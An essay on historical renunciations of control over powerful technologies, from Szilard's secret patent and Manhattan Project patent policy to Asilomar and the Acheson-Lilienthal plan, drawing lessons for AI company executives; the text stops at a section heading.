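# Leaders who voluntarily gave up control over powerful technologies, and what this suggests about AI executives

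## What control over a technology is and how it can be given up

Control over a technology is the power to decide how people build, use or withhold it where the rules leave the choice open. Scientists, heads of state, company founders and inventors have held this power. Some gave up weapons, votes, patents or the running of a shared system when no law required them to, which is known as renunciation. Others said they would give up control but kept it. This difference matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because private companies now build most of the leading systems. According to *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review essay on AI and international law, by 2022 industry had released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford University's AI Index tracked. A few executives therefore hold much of the control over AI that anyone could give up.

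Giving away wealth is different from giving up control. Mark Zuckerberg pledged in 2015 to give away 99 percent of his Facebook shares during his lifetime, but he kept a majority of the votes. Mark Pincus, who founded the games company Zynga, exchanged his extra-vote shares for ordinary ones in 2018, which left him as rich as before but ended his control of the shareholders' vote.

### Ownership and the decisions nobody foresaw

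Pincus gave up, and Zuckerberg kept, what economists call "residual rights of control". No contract can cover every situation, so somebody has to decide what happens in the cases it leaves out. In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, Grossman and Hart (1986) called the rights listed in a contract "specific rights" and all the others "residual rights". They defined owning an asset as holding the residual rights over it.

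Grossman and Hart's simplest example is a publisher who orders a fixed number of copies from a printer. The book sells better than expected and the publisher wants more, but the contract doesn't cover a second print run, so the decision belongs to whoever owns the press. In their model the two sides will normally strike a bargain, but the owner of the press can charge more because they can refuse. Both sides know this from the start, and it affects how much effort and money each puts into the relationship before any dispute arises.

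The most important decisions about a new technology are often ones nobody foresaw. People drafting a company charter or research contract cannot describe an invention that does not exist yet. A leader can therefore sign away a long list of specific rights and lose very little control, if they still decide whatever the list leaves out.

Grossman and Hart argue that owners who keep the residual rights cannot bind themselves to use them sparingly. A firm that buys its supplier might want to promise the supplier's managers that it will intervene only when that helps, but nobody can write an enforceable contract that holds it to this, because residual rights are by definition powers that nobody could specify in advance. Owners who want others to count on their restraint have to give up some of the rights.

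### Authority on paper and in practice

Still, the legal owner is not always the one who decides. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. They noted that shareholders have limited control over their board, that top executives may dominate the board, and that those executives often approve whatever their divisions propose.

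In their model, the cause is information. A superior and a subordinate each try to find out which of several projects is worth doing. If the superior learns the answer, she picks the project she likes best, whatever the subordinate recommends. If she doesn't, she approves his proposal, because he knows more than she does and their aims overlap enough to make his choice better than a guess. Suppose the superior finds out what she needs to know 20 percent of the time and the subordinate 90 percent. The superior holds all the formal authority throughout, but she really decides in only 20 percent of cases. The subordinate decides in 72 percent (the 80 percent in which she is uninformed, times 0.9), and in the remaining 8 percent neither knows enough to act. Aghion and Tirole show that overload, urgent deadlines and having several superiors give subordinates more real authority.

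A founder who gives a board the last word may go on making most of the decisions if the founder still understands the product best and decides what the board hears about it. In this model, that founder is in the subordinate's position. Retained control is whatever control a leader still has after the handover, in law or in practice. The founder gives up more control if the board has its own staff, time and sources of information, and more still if the founder cannot reverse the transfer, since in Aghion and Tirole's case of true delegation the former superior can no longer overrule decisions.

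### Why promises to give up control are hard to believe

People who might rely on a transfer of control also have to judge whether the giver will try to undo it. This is known as the commitment problem. Someone can make a sincere promise today but have good reason to break it next year, and so be unable to convince others that they will keep it.

Giving up freedom can be a source of strength, as the economist Thomas Schelling argued in the classic treatment of the subject, *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). Textbooks list the "right" to be sued among the privileges of a corporation, and Schelling pointed out that this right is what allows a company to make promises at all, because few would lend to a borrower they could not take to court. He was mostly interested in people who give up freedom to get their way. In one of his examples, a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000 makes an enforceable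 bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him more in total than the house is worth to him, so the seller faces a buyer who will not go above $16,000.

The bet is weak because the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to cancel it. Any renunciation that relies on a recipient (the person, body or public that gains the control) to enforce it has the same weakness, because whoever can enforce a promise can usually waive it.

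Schelling also saw a problem with promises when nobody can check whether they are kept. In 1950 the American agency that ran the Marshall Plan announced that it would give larger allotments to countries with sound policies and smaller ones to the rest. It had not set the base amounts, so nobody could have told afterwards whether a country's allotment had been raised or cut, which made the plan hard to believe. There is the same reason to doubt a leader who offers to share control without saying how much there is to share.

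Some of Schelling's remedies change the situation itself. Two countries that want to keep an island out of military use may have to destroy its usefulness. Two donors who will each give a million dollars to the Red Cross only if the other does can split the gift into small instalments, so that neither ever risks more than one. That second device matters for conditional offers, in which a leader promises to give up control only if others act first or act too. Jon Elster, a political theorist, sorted the ways in which people bind themselves in *Ulysses Revisited* (2009): they remove an option altogether, make it more costly, or arrange that it becomes available only after a delay. (They also sometimes keep themselves from learning that it exists.)

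Kings faced the problem for centuries, usually over money. A ruler can build a record of responsible behavior or accept constraints that prevent him from breaking the rules. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, found that the first method had very rarely worked. In 1617 James I of England borrowed almost £100,000 in London for one year at 10 percent. When the year was up, he paid the interest but refused to return the principal and demanded a renewal, and the lenders waited until 1628 for their money. The Crown did this even though it had good reason to protect its reputation as a borrower. North and Weingast's explanation is that rulers at war feared for their survival, and a ruler who might not be on the throne in five years cares little about what lenders will think by then.

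After the Glorious Revolution of 1688, which replaced James II with William and Mary, the Crown needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of its loans and could no longer dismiss judges at will. Lenders responded by lending more at lower rates. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. Interest on long-term loans fell from 14 percent in the early 1690s to between 6 and 8 percent by the end of the decade, and to 3 percent in the 1730s.

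Historians dispute how much of this the new constitution explains. *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?* (Cox 2012) reports that critics think the important reforms came gradually before 1688 and that interest rates did not improve sharply afterward. It defends the view that 1688 was a watershed, but attributes this to a different set of reforms. *Credible Commitment in Early Modern Europe* (Stasavage 2002) argues that adding bodies with a veto is neither necessary nor sufficient to make a promise credible. In England after 1688, the government's credit rose and fell depending on which party controlled Parliament and the ministries, because the Whig coalition included the government's creditors. In France, a 1715 proposal for limited government aimed to make it easier to repudiate the debt. A board or trust with a veto therefore protects a promise only if its members want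 the promise kept.

### A worked example

The argument so far fits into one line. A promise to leave control where it is will hold while

chance of enforcement × penalty + lost reputation > gain from taking control back.

Suppose a founder has given the deciding votes in a company to an independent trust. Getting them back would be worth $5 million to the founder, but trying would bring a 50% chance of a $40 million court penalty. It would also cost the founder $10 million, whatever the court decided, because people would trust the founder less. The expected cost is 0.5 × $40 million + $10 million = $30 million, six times the gain, so the founder doesn't try to get the votes back.

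Then the technology succeeds, and the value of control rises a hundredfold to $500 million. Breaking the promise still costs the founder $30 million, and certain enforcement would raise that only to $50 million. If the odds of enforcement stayed even, the penalty would have to exceed $980 million to hold the founder to the promise, almost 25 times the original figure. And if the founder believes that the company will collapse without a change of control, the $10 million reputational cost shrinks towards nothing, as it did for kings at war.

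A court order returning the votes to the trust would deter the founder more than a fine, because the founder would gain nothing by trying to take them back. But the trustees could decide not to seek the order, and a founder with $500 million at stake could offer them a lot in exchange. No such bargain can restore a dismantled weapon or withdraw a published design, though the weapon's owner may be able to build another.

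Considering only financial gain also understates the problem. Some leaders want control because they think a rival would use the technology worse, and to them the benefit of taking control back may seem larger than any fine a court could impose.

### Six questions to ask of a renunciation

These ideas yield six questions that apply equally to a physicist, a president and a chief executive.

1. What did the giver hand over? A share of the profits, a list of specific rights and the residual right to decide are very different gifts.
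2. Who received it? A recipient may be a rival, a friend, a government or the public at large, and may or may not have the knowledge and the will to use what it has gained.
3. What did the giver get, or escape? Payment, security, praise, a tax saving and relief from a lawsuit all belong in the answer.
4. What did the giver keep? This covers real authority, such as expertise or the loyalty of staff, as well as votes and offices.
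5. What would it cost to take control back? The answer should reflect what the technology is worth now, which may be far more than it was on the day of the promise.
6. Who could check? Verification means that someone other than the giver can establish that the control has gone.

### What "voluntary" can mean

Few leaders give up power without any pressure, so if "voluntary" meant purely generous, there would be almost no cases to study. But a signature doesn't show that a decision was voluntary, because people can be forced to sign. The Stuart kings called their forced levies loans, but the people who paid were not volunteers, since the Crown imprisoned leading refusers of the 1626 levy or held them ready for service abroad. A workable test is whether the leader could lawfully have kept control, with consequences that people in that position sometimes accept.

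Giving up control in return for payment passes this test easily. Parliament repeatedly offered the early Stuarts revenue in exchange for limits on royal power, and they turned it down, which shows that a king could refuse. William III accepted a similar bargain after 1688, and Parliament gave him enough tax revenue to fight a major war against France. North and Weingast add that the removal of two earlier kings left the Crown facing a credible threat. William's acceptance was voluntary in the sense that he could have refused, and it also served him well, which helps to explain why it lasted. Giving up control needs less enforcement when the giver keeps benefiting from it than when it rests on a moment of conviction.

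Public criticism, a staff revolt and a threat of invasion all put some pressure on an owner to give up control, but only the threat of invasion may be more than anyone could be expected to withstand. A pending law is harder to judge. An owner who gives up in March what a statute will take away in December has given up nine months of control. If doing so persuades legislators to drop the bill, the owner may even benefit, because a promise has replaced a binding rule. The act still counts as voluntary, but it is weak evidence of what the same person would do with no law in prospect.

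### How far the cases can be trusted

Past renunciations can show how a method of giving up control works and where it fails, but not how often leaders give up control or how likely any executive is to do so, because there are few cases and the famous ones are a skewed sample. People write books about the inventor who gave away a patent that changed an industry, but they rarely record the thousands who kept theirs or those who gave away something that turned out to be worthless. Even if every celebrated case had an outside inspector, that would not prove that inspectors make renunciations last, because failed renunciations that also had inspectors may have been forgotten.

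Stories about leaders also risk crediting character for what circumstances produced. *Silicon Sovereigns* finds a strong element of the "great man of history" in Verity Harding's book *AI Needs You* (2024), which draws lessons for AI from the space race, in vitro fertilization and the early internet. The essay also questions Harding's choice of examples, because a single private owner now dominates the American space program that she presented as a model of public leadership.

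Whether nuclear technology is a good comparison for AI is disputed. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. These works note that both technologies came from scientific breakthroughs, have civilian and military uses, and could cause harm on a global scale. They also list serious differences. States controlled nuclear technology from early on, whereas private firms lead in AI. AI has uses across the whole economy, and no event comparable to Hiroshima has produced agreement about its dangers. Several of the works add that there has been only one nuclear age, that its records are biased, and that we can't observe what would have happened otherwise.

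The most important difference between nuclear technology and AI for renunciation is physical. Inspectors can weigh uranium and count warheads, and a state that ships its uranium abroad no longer has it. The core of an AI system is a file of numbers, called weights, and a company can hand over one copy and keep another. Hatz still defends the comparison, arguing that much of its value does not depend on close similarity because it supplies concepts, shows what has failed, and makes ambitious proposals thinkable. *Silicon Sovereigns* draws on the historian Waqar Zaidi's work to describe two failures between the 1920s and the 1940s, when British and American internationalists tried to place first aviation and then atomic energy under international organizations.

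## Handing scientific authority to a government

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany for London, tried to hand control of nuclear energy to a government before anyone knew how to release it. In 1933 he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. If a nucleus that absorbed one neutron gave off two, those could enter two more nuclei, and the reaction would grow. Szilard applied for a British patent on the idea the next year. By 1954 control over atomic energy had passed from a few physicists to the American government. The physicists gave up some of that control freely, but lost most of it under pressure or by law.

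### Szilard's secret patent

Inventors normally have to publish an invention to patent it, but British law let the inventor of a weapon assign the patent to the Crown, which could keep it secret. Szilard filed his application in June 1934 and completed it in April 1935, according to the historian Alex Wellerstein's blog, Restricted Data. The Patent Office accepted it in March 1936 but withheld it at Szilard's request, and it stayed secret until 1949. Szilard's biographer William Lanouette says Szilard assigned the patent to the Admiralty, which ran the Royal Navy, in 1936, according to *How Albert Einstein Helped Blackmail President Roosevelt Over Manhattan Project Funding*.

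Accounts of his motive differ. Lanouette thinks Szilard wanted to stop Germany from developing the technology first. Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), describes a patent as the only way scientists could then restrict how others used their work. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014), Wellerstein argued to Grace that Szilard never expected a patent to stop the Germans, but that a secret weapons patent would oblige military and technical officials to look closely at the idea, and they might then pay for research. They didn't fund any, and Wellerstein thinks the patent achieved little except to keep Szilard interested in the subject. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studied Szilard as an early case of someone preparing for a dangerous technology, left his motive open. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), the patent neither kept nuclear technology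 secret nor brought it to the military's attention.

The officials had reason to pass it over. Nobody discovered fission, the splitting of a heavy nucleus such as uranium's, until December 1938. Szilard could only claim that if some element gave off more neutrons than it absorbed, a machine could draw energy from it. He knew of no such element, and his main example was a reaction between carbon and beryllium that might have kept going but would not have grown. He therefore gave the Admiralty the right to stop others from building something that would not have worked. He kept his head start in thinking about chain reactions, which proved far more valuable once fission was known. Nobody had asked or paid for the patent, so it was a real gift, but a very small one.

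### The 1939 attempt to stop publication

Szilard was living in New York when news of fission arrived in January 1939. He asked the physicists at Columbia University to keep their work on it secret, and Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist there, answered "Nuts!" Fermi doubted that a chain reaction would happen and regarded publication as basic to scientific morality. On February 2 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the main French group. He warned that if fission released neutrons, it might lead to extremely dangerous bombs, and he promised to cable if American physicists agreed to stop publishing. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about his own fission work and did not mention secrecy. According to Weart, the French knew from this that they had competition. They waited some weeks for a cable, then published their finding that fission does release neutrons.

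The Columbia group had found the same thing. It sent its papers to the *Physical Review* on March 16, the day after German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia. A few days later Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, pressed Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi still disliked the idea but said he would go along with the majority. On March 31 their friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a plan to Paris. Physicists would keep submitting papers to journals, so that the date of arrival would show who had made a discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts in the meantime.

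The plan won more support than its proponents had expected. In Britain, Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft promised to help and expected *Nature* and the Royal Society to cooperate. Niels Bohr, visiting from Copenhagen, doubted that anyone could keep such results from military experts, but he drafted a letter telling his institute to wait before publishing. A group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington agreed to withhold its papers, and the editor of the *Physical Review* also joined the plan.

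Joliot refused, both because he believed in open science and for practical reasons. If his group withheld its results and another group published, the French would lose the credit, and perhaps with it the money they needed to develop nuclear power. He also thought that manuscripts passing between four countries would reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway. He believed the secret was already known, because an American news service had reported that the Carnegie group had seen neutrons from uranium. The group had seen neutrons, but these were a harmless by-product that appeared seconds after fission. The French cabled that the proposal was "very reasonable but comes too late", and then that they would publish.

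Each laboratory offered to stay silent only if the others did, because none wanted another to take the credit. Schelling's device of splitting a gift into small instalments couldn't have helped much, because a single published measurement would give everyone what the other laboratories were withholding. Joliot also had little reason to believe the offer. It came from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia department, and the one letter he had from Fermi gave him reason to doubt it. Weart thinks the French might have taken the offer more seriously if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them.

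On April 22 *Nature* printed the French estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). George Thomson decided to warn the British government, and German physicists wrote to their country's education ministry and War Office. Both countries soon had official research programs.

### How self-censorship became government secrecy

Szilard then asked the American government to impose secrecy, and it declined. At a meeting of the government's uranium committee in April 1940, an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves as they saw fit. Szilard had already withheld his own paper on how to build a reactor. He now asked Fermi to withhold a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. Fermi lost his temper, but he kept the measurement secret after George Pegram, the senior physicist who looked after the Columbia group,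 asked him to.

Weart suggests that publishing Fermi's figure might have changed the course of the war. A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing them, and carbon was the cheap choice. Later in 1940, German physicists wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons, so they turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, and never got enough of it. Nobody can know whether they would have built a working reactor if they had seen Fermi's figure.

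In June 1940 two Berkeley physicists who had not seen their work's connection with fission published a description of the first step in making plutonium, the material of the Nagasaki bomb. Colleagues as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, a member of a National Research Council committee, wrote to journal editors on his own initiative and asked them to send him papers on fission before printing them. He promised to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates. Within a few weeks, without any official taking part, he and his colleagues controlled all American publication on fission.

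Breit's arrangement is the clearest voluntary sacrifice in this history. The physicists gave up publication, the main reward of their profession, though no law required it and no one paid them. (Szilard had proposed a fund to give extra pay to younger physicists, who had not yet made their reputations, but he did not get it.) However, they did not agree on when the secrecy should end or who could end it. Wellerstein told Grace that control then moved gradually, between 1939 and 1943, from the physicists to civilian government agencies and then to the Army. In 1940, a physicist who disagreed with Breit could have sent his paper to a journal anyway, but after the Army took over he could have gone to prison for it. The people who built the system expected it to be temporary, and even military planners thought most of the secrecy would end soon after the war.

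### Patents as a tool of government control

The government also wanted to own the inventions. In the summer of 1942, President Franklin Roosevelt ordered officials to use patents to control the bomb project as far as they could, according to the official history by the Manhattan District (1946), the Army organization that ran it. No enemy would respect an American patent in wartime, as the law professor Randal Picker (2014) points out, so the officials must have had another purpose. In *The Secret Patents for the Atomic Bomb*, Wellerstein explains the program partly as a way to stop scientists or contractors from using their inventions to influence atomic policy. In *Patenting the bomb* (2008), he calls it an ad hoc attempt at legal control, made while the bomb was new and almost unregulated.

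The government took control of inventions through its contracts. Under its older patent clause, a contractor could patent and own whatever it invented, while the government got a license for military use. Under the new clause, a government officer alone decided who would own each invention. Officials renegotiated the earlier contracts and backdated the change to the day each one began. In Grossman and Hart's terms, the new clause gave the government the residual rights, because it let the government decide who would own inventions that did not exist yet. By the end of 1946, the project's patent lawyers had recorded 5,600 inventions and approved 2,100 of them for patent applications.

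Scientists had little room to bargain over these terms. Consultants had to sign before anyone told them about the project, and civil servants and soldiers had to assign everything they invented on it. Members of the government's first uranium committee assigned their inventions without taking a profit, though no contract bound them. Turchetti (2006), in *For Slow Neutrons, Slow Pay*, concludes that commercial contractors generally got better terms than academic scientists. Some companies kept the sole license for uses outside atomic energy, and General Electric at first insisted on owning any invention that was not important to the project.

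Szilard tried to resist, hoping that his ownership of earlier inventions would give him a say in how the project was run. On December 4, 1942, two days after Fermi's team in Chicago ran the first nuclear reactor, an administrator asked him to file a patent on the chain reaction. Szilard first wanted to know the policy on inventions he had made before the government paid for any of the work. General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, told him he could sign over his rights or leave. According to a notice in the UC San Diego Library's *Szilard and the Manhattan Project*, by August 1943 Szilard's employment had been suspended until the two sides settled the matter. In December he was still asking for his salary since January.

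Szilard settled for $15,417.60, which covered inventions from before November 1940. Lanouette, whom Turchetti cites, reports that the payment met only his expenses and a customary one-dollar fee, and that Szilard thought the chain-reaction patent alone was worth much more. In November 1955 he complained to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that had taken over from the Army, that officials had pressured him. The commission's general manager replied, in a letter now in the UC San Diego Library, that the talks had been long, that Szilard had had his own lawyer, and that the commission saw no reason to do more.

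Szilard formally sold his patent rights to the government, but he was under so much pressure that it effectively took most of them. The transfer still just passes the test for a voluntary act, because he could lawfully have kept his patents and left. He would then have lost his job and any influence over a weapon that he had worried about since 1934. A lawyer could make sure he understood the offer, but could not remove that pressure. Groves had also drafted a letter in 1942 proposing that the government intern Szilard, though he never sent it, according to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a history by the US Department of Energy.

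### Fermi's slow-neutron patent

Fermi had a stronger legal position, because his most important patent predated the project and no wartime contract covered it. In Rome in October 1934, he put paraffin wax between a neutron source and various targets, and the targets became far more radioactive. Hydrogen in the wax had slowed the neutrons, which made them more likely to react. Fermi and his colleagues quickly applied for patents and received the American one in July 1940. The Chicago reactor and the reactors that followed it worked by slowing neutrons.

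Officials promised to compensate the owners of older patents and then delayed. The government was already using Fermi's patented process, so he could not withhold it. Under the Espionage Act, he could not explain the patent's new value to Gabriello Giannini, the businessman who managed it for a share of the proceeds. Meanwhile, the government got the rights to 18 patents on Fermi's wartime inventions for a symbolic dollar.

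Turchetti followed the negotiation through the letters of those involved. The sums changed as follows.

| Date | Sum | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| May 1944 | about $450,000 | Price Fermi would have considered for an outright sale |
| October 1945 | about $900,000 | Figure agreed with Vannevar Bush, the government's head of wartime research |
| June 1946 | $450,000 | Minimum the inventors' lawyer offered to accept |
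| October 1948 | $1.9 million | Formal claim: $1 million, plus $100,000 a year until the patent expired |
| August 1950 | $10 million | Giannini's petition to the US Court of Claims |
| Summer 1953 | $300,000 | Payment by the AEC |

Bush wanted to settle, but the AEC took over the case in 1947 and did not finish writing rules for handling claims until June 1948. In 1949 its lawyer, Bennett Boskey, denied that the slow-neutron process had been essential to the bomb. He added that Italy's peace treaty had weakened the claims of the inventors who were still Italian citizens, and that Fermi could not claim against the government while he sat on the commission's advisory committee. The Justice Department found that Fermi had committed no crime but did have a conflict of interest.

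Giannini then asked for $10 million, partly to attract the press, although Fermi had warned him that this would turn the public against them. Less than a month later Bruno Pontecorvo, one of the inventors, fled to the Soviet Union, and the others became anxious to settle at almost any price. Each received about $28,000 after tax. The commission kept Pontecorvo's share because he was officially missing.

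Fermi told his co-inventor Emilio Segrè in 1949 that he would probably never have begun the claim if he had been the only inventor, so he might have given his own share away. The physicist Luis Alvarez told Segrè that refugees whom America had taken in ought to hand over the patent in thanks. But the other inventors wanted payment, and the commission could wait longer than they could. Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski, two French physicists, had done better in Britain, where they assigned their patents in return for more than double their salaries and a promised 14 percent of the profits. Unlike Fermi, whose process was already in use when he bargained, they negotiated before the British had what they wanted.

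### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

Many of the project's scientists had campaigned for the law that created the AEC. In October 1945 the War Department backed the May–Johnson bill, which would have let serving officers run atomic energy and imposed severe penalties for breaches of secrecy. President Harry Truman supported it at first, according to the Nuclear Museum. Scientists at Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos organized against it, founded what became the Federation of American Scientists and lobbied Congress for civilian control. But some of the most senior figures supported the bill, including Bush, Fermi and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory. Truman later dropped his support, and on August 1, 1946, he signed a rival bill by Senator Brien McMahon that gave control to five civilian commissioners.

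The scientists won the argument over who should hold the power, but they did not regain it themselves. They had already learned how little say they had over the bomb. In July 1945, 68 of them at Chicago signed a petition by Szilard urging Truman not to use it on Japan, but the petition never reached him.

The Act took patent rights from inventors, who could dispute the compensation but could not refuse to give the rights up. Congress revoked every patent on inventions useful only for atomic weapons or for producing their nuclear material, barred new ones, and promised compensation. It also let the commission buy or seize related patents. Opponents called this the "Soviet" part of the law. Supporters thought it would prevent private monopolies and saw it as temporary until international control, which the Acheson–Lilienthal report and the Baruch Plan proposed that year. Turchetti found that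 the commission paid on only two sets of claims. It spent $700,000 in all, which included the $300,000 for Fermi's patent and, by Wellerstein's account, $100,000 for each inventor in the group that had patented plutonium. Companies such as General Electric and Westinghouse could then get licenses from the commission, and foreign governments spent at least $20 billion on American nuclear products over the following decade.

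The Act also made information about atomic weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, unless the commission released it. In 1956 Szilard was still writing to the commission to get back his own wartime papers, including the petition. He explained in a letter, now in the UC San Diego Library, that he had declassified the petition in 1945 with the Army's approval. The Army later asked him to make it secret again, but by then he had handed out copies and kept no record of who had them.

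The scientists kept the power to advise. The Act set up a General Advisory Committee, with Oppenheimer as its first chairman and Fermi among its members. Only one of the first five commissioners was a scientist, so the committee had great influence, much as Aghion and Tirole's model would predict when a superior knows less than a subordinate. That influence lasted until the government found other experts. In October 1949 the committee advised against a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb, and Fermi and Isidor Rabi called the weapon evil in any light. Teller and Ernest Lawrence, who had invented the cyclotron, argued for it, and in January 1950 Truman ordered the work to go ahead.

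### Oppenheimer's clearance

Oppenheimer's case showed how easily the government could withdraw a scientist's remaining influence. By 1953 he had left the committee but still advised the commission, and he needed a security clearance to see secret material. The commission suspended his clearance that December. The charges included his past ties to Communists, his false statements to security officers during the war, and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. After a hearing in the spring of 1954, a three-member board found him loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The commissioners agreed, four to one, on June 29, one day before his contract was due to expire. Henry Smyth, the only scientist among them, dissented.

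The commission's majority denied that it was punishing Oppenheimer for his opinions, and cited defects of character and his associations instead. His defenders never accepted this. In 2022 the US energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, vacated the decision because the commission had violated its own rules. Whatever its motive, the commission could end Oppenheimer's influence without disputing his knowledge of physics, because his advice was useful only while he had access to secrets, and the government controlled that access. Scientists who had helped to build the secrecy system in 1940 could not appeal to anyone outside it.

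### Recombinant DNA

Biologists faced a similar choice in the 1970s and kept far more control. By 1973 they could join DNA from different organisms, a technique known as recombinant DNA. Some feared that bacteria carrying genes from a tumor virus might escape from a laboratory and infect people. In a July 1974 letter in *Science*, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked researchers everywhere to put off the experiments that worried the group most. These would have given bacteria new toxins, new resistance to antibiotics, or DNA from animal viruses. The group also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main government funder of American biomedical research, to consider writing guidelines.

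In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California. They agreed to resume most recombinant DNA research under precautions that grew stricter with the estimated risk, and to keep postponing the most dangerous experiments. The NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976, and laboratories that broke them could lose their funding.

The biologists' pause was easier to sustain than the secrecy physicists attempted in 1939, because the biologists stopped certain experiments but kept publishing, while the physicists kept experimenting and tried to keep the results secret. A single French paper ruined Szilard's plan, whereas a biologist who broke the moratorium would have added one risky experiment without undoing everyone else's restraint. A biologist also had little to gain by breaking it, since no one could claim credit for the result without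 admitting to the experiment. And no war was coming that would lead an army to take over the arrangement.

Critics, including Senator Edward Kennedy in 1975, objected that the scientists were making public policy in private. The Asilomar organizers had limited the agenda mostly to laboratory safety, leaving out biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings. The NIH also both funded and regulated the research. Defenders of the meeting replied that the scientists had raised the alarm before any government knew of the danger, that journalists had attended, and that biologists were best placed to judge the safety questions, which were urgent. The NIH also held a public hearing before issuing the guidelines.

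That reply is convincing for the moratorium, which somebody had to start quickly, but less convincing for the rules that followed. Residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard planned a new laboratory for the work, had as much at stake as the biologists. In 1976 the city council held hearings and imposed a temporary halt on the riskier experiments. A review board of residents with no expertise in the field studied the question for months and recommended allowing the research with some extra safeguards. This suggests that outsiders could have taken part earlier without stopping the science.

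The biologists voluntarily paused some experiments for about seven months. The power to make the rules went to an agency that relied on their advice and shared their interest in continuing the research, so they kept much of their authority in practice. In 1977, many leading biologists lobbied against bills in Congress that would have replaced the guidelines with binding law, and none of the bills passed.

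## Offering up or destroying a weapon

In June 1946 the United States offered to give up its atomic bombs, then the only ones in the world, if other countries accepted international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union rejected the terms, and the United States kept its bombs. Later governments did give up weapons. President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969. South Africa took apart six atomic bombs in 1990 and 1991, and by 1996 Ukraine had sent Russia all the Soviet nuclear warheads left on Ukrainian soil.

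| Case | What the giver held | Order of steps | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1946 | The world's only atomic bombs | Others would accept controls first, and the bombs would go last | A proposed international authority that never came into being |
| United States, 1969 | Biological weapons, alongside a large nuclear arsenal | Renunciation first, treaty later | Nobody outside the government |
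| South Africa, 1990–1993 | Six bombs of its own design | Dismantling, then a treaty, then disclosure | International inspectors, after the event |
| Ukraine, 1994–1996 | Warheads that only Moscow could launch | Warheads left in return for fuel, aid and written assurances | Russia, which received them, and American inspectors |

### An authority to own the uranium

While scientists campaigned for civilian control of atomic energy at home, the State Department worked on a plan for international control. In January 1946 Secretary of State James Byrnes set up a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson. The committee turned to five consultants led by David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency. Oppenheimer was their expert on physics, and the others largely followed his lead.

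The consultants doubted that inspection alone could work. If countries only promised to mine uranium for peaceful purposes, inspectors would have to find out what each mine was for. The consultants proposed that a new United Nations body, the Atomic Development Authority, should own the dangerous parts of the industry everywhere. It would control the world's uranium and thorium, run the mines and refineries, and operate every plant able to make bomb material, including the American plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford. Anyone else who opened a uranium mine would be breaking the rules, whatever they meant to do with the ore. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (Atomic Archive) describes this as one of the plan's great advantages, because inspectors would only have to detect a forbidden activity, without having to establish the motive behind it.

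National governments and companies could still run small research reactors and other safe facilities under license. The Authority would do its own research on explosives, since only the best-informed body could tell which activities were dangerous, and it would revise the line between safe and dangerous activities as discoveries were made. It would therefore hold the residual rights over atomic energy as well as specific ones. Its plants would be spread across many countries, so that if one government seized those on its soil, the others would have warning and plants on their own soil.

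Part of the scheme was based on a technical mistake. The consultants hoped to "denature" reactor fuel by mixing in material that would make it useless for bombs. They admitted that a country with enough skill and equipment might reverse the process, and other scientists soon criticized them for relying on denaturing.

### When the bombs would go

At first the consultants gave no timetable for the American handover. According to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for Congress, they thought writing distrust into the plan would put other countries off, and they added a section on stages only because Acheson's committee insisted. Vannevar Bush, a member of the committee, pointed out that American troops were going home while the Soviet army remained large. If the United States gave up the bomb in a single step, the Soviet Union would be the stronger power. General Groves, another member, wanted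 the stages to show what position Americans would be in if another country double-crossed them.

The revised plan set only the first step, which was to survey the world's uranium and thorium and bring them under control. The United States would give some theory to negotiators at once, and practical details to the Authority as it took over each activity. The nations would decide later when to transfer the plants, the Los Alamos laboratory and the bombs. The section on the transition in Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* reassured Americans that the main plants would stay in the United States throughout, so a breakdown at any point would leave the country well placed to make atomic weapons.

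Acheson noted in his covering letter that the plan did not require the United States to stop making bombs when the Authority opened. The consultants also left open whether the Authority would destroy the bombs or keep them. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) write that this vagueness was probably deliberate, because some Americans wanted the bombs destroyed and others wanted the United Nations to have them.

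The value of the American offer depended on how long the country's monopoly would otherwise last. The consultants reported a general view that the situation would change profoundly within five to twenty years. Bush and James Conant, another wartime science official, had warned in 1944 that a rival could catch up in about four years. Groves usually said twenty, partly because he was secretly trying to buy up the world's good uranium ore. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. The Americans were therefore offering to give up a lead that would soon have ended anyway, although many of them thought they were being asked to give up much more.

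### Baruch's penalties and the veto

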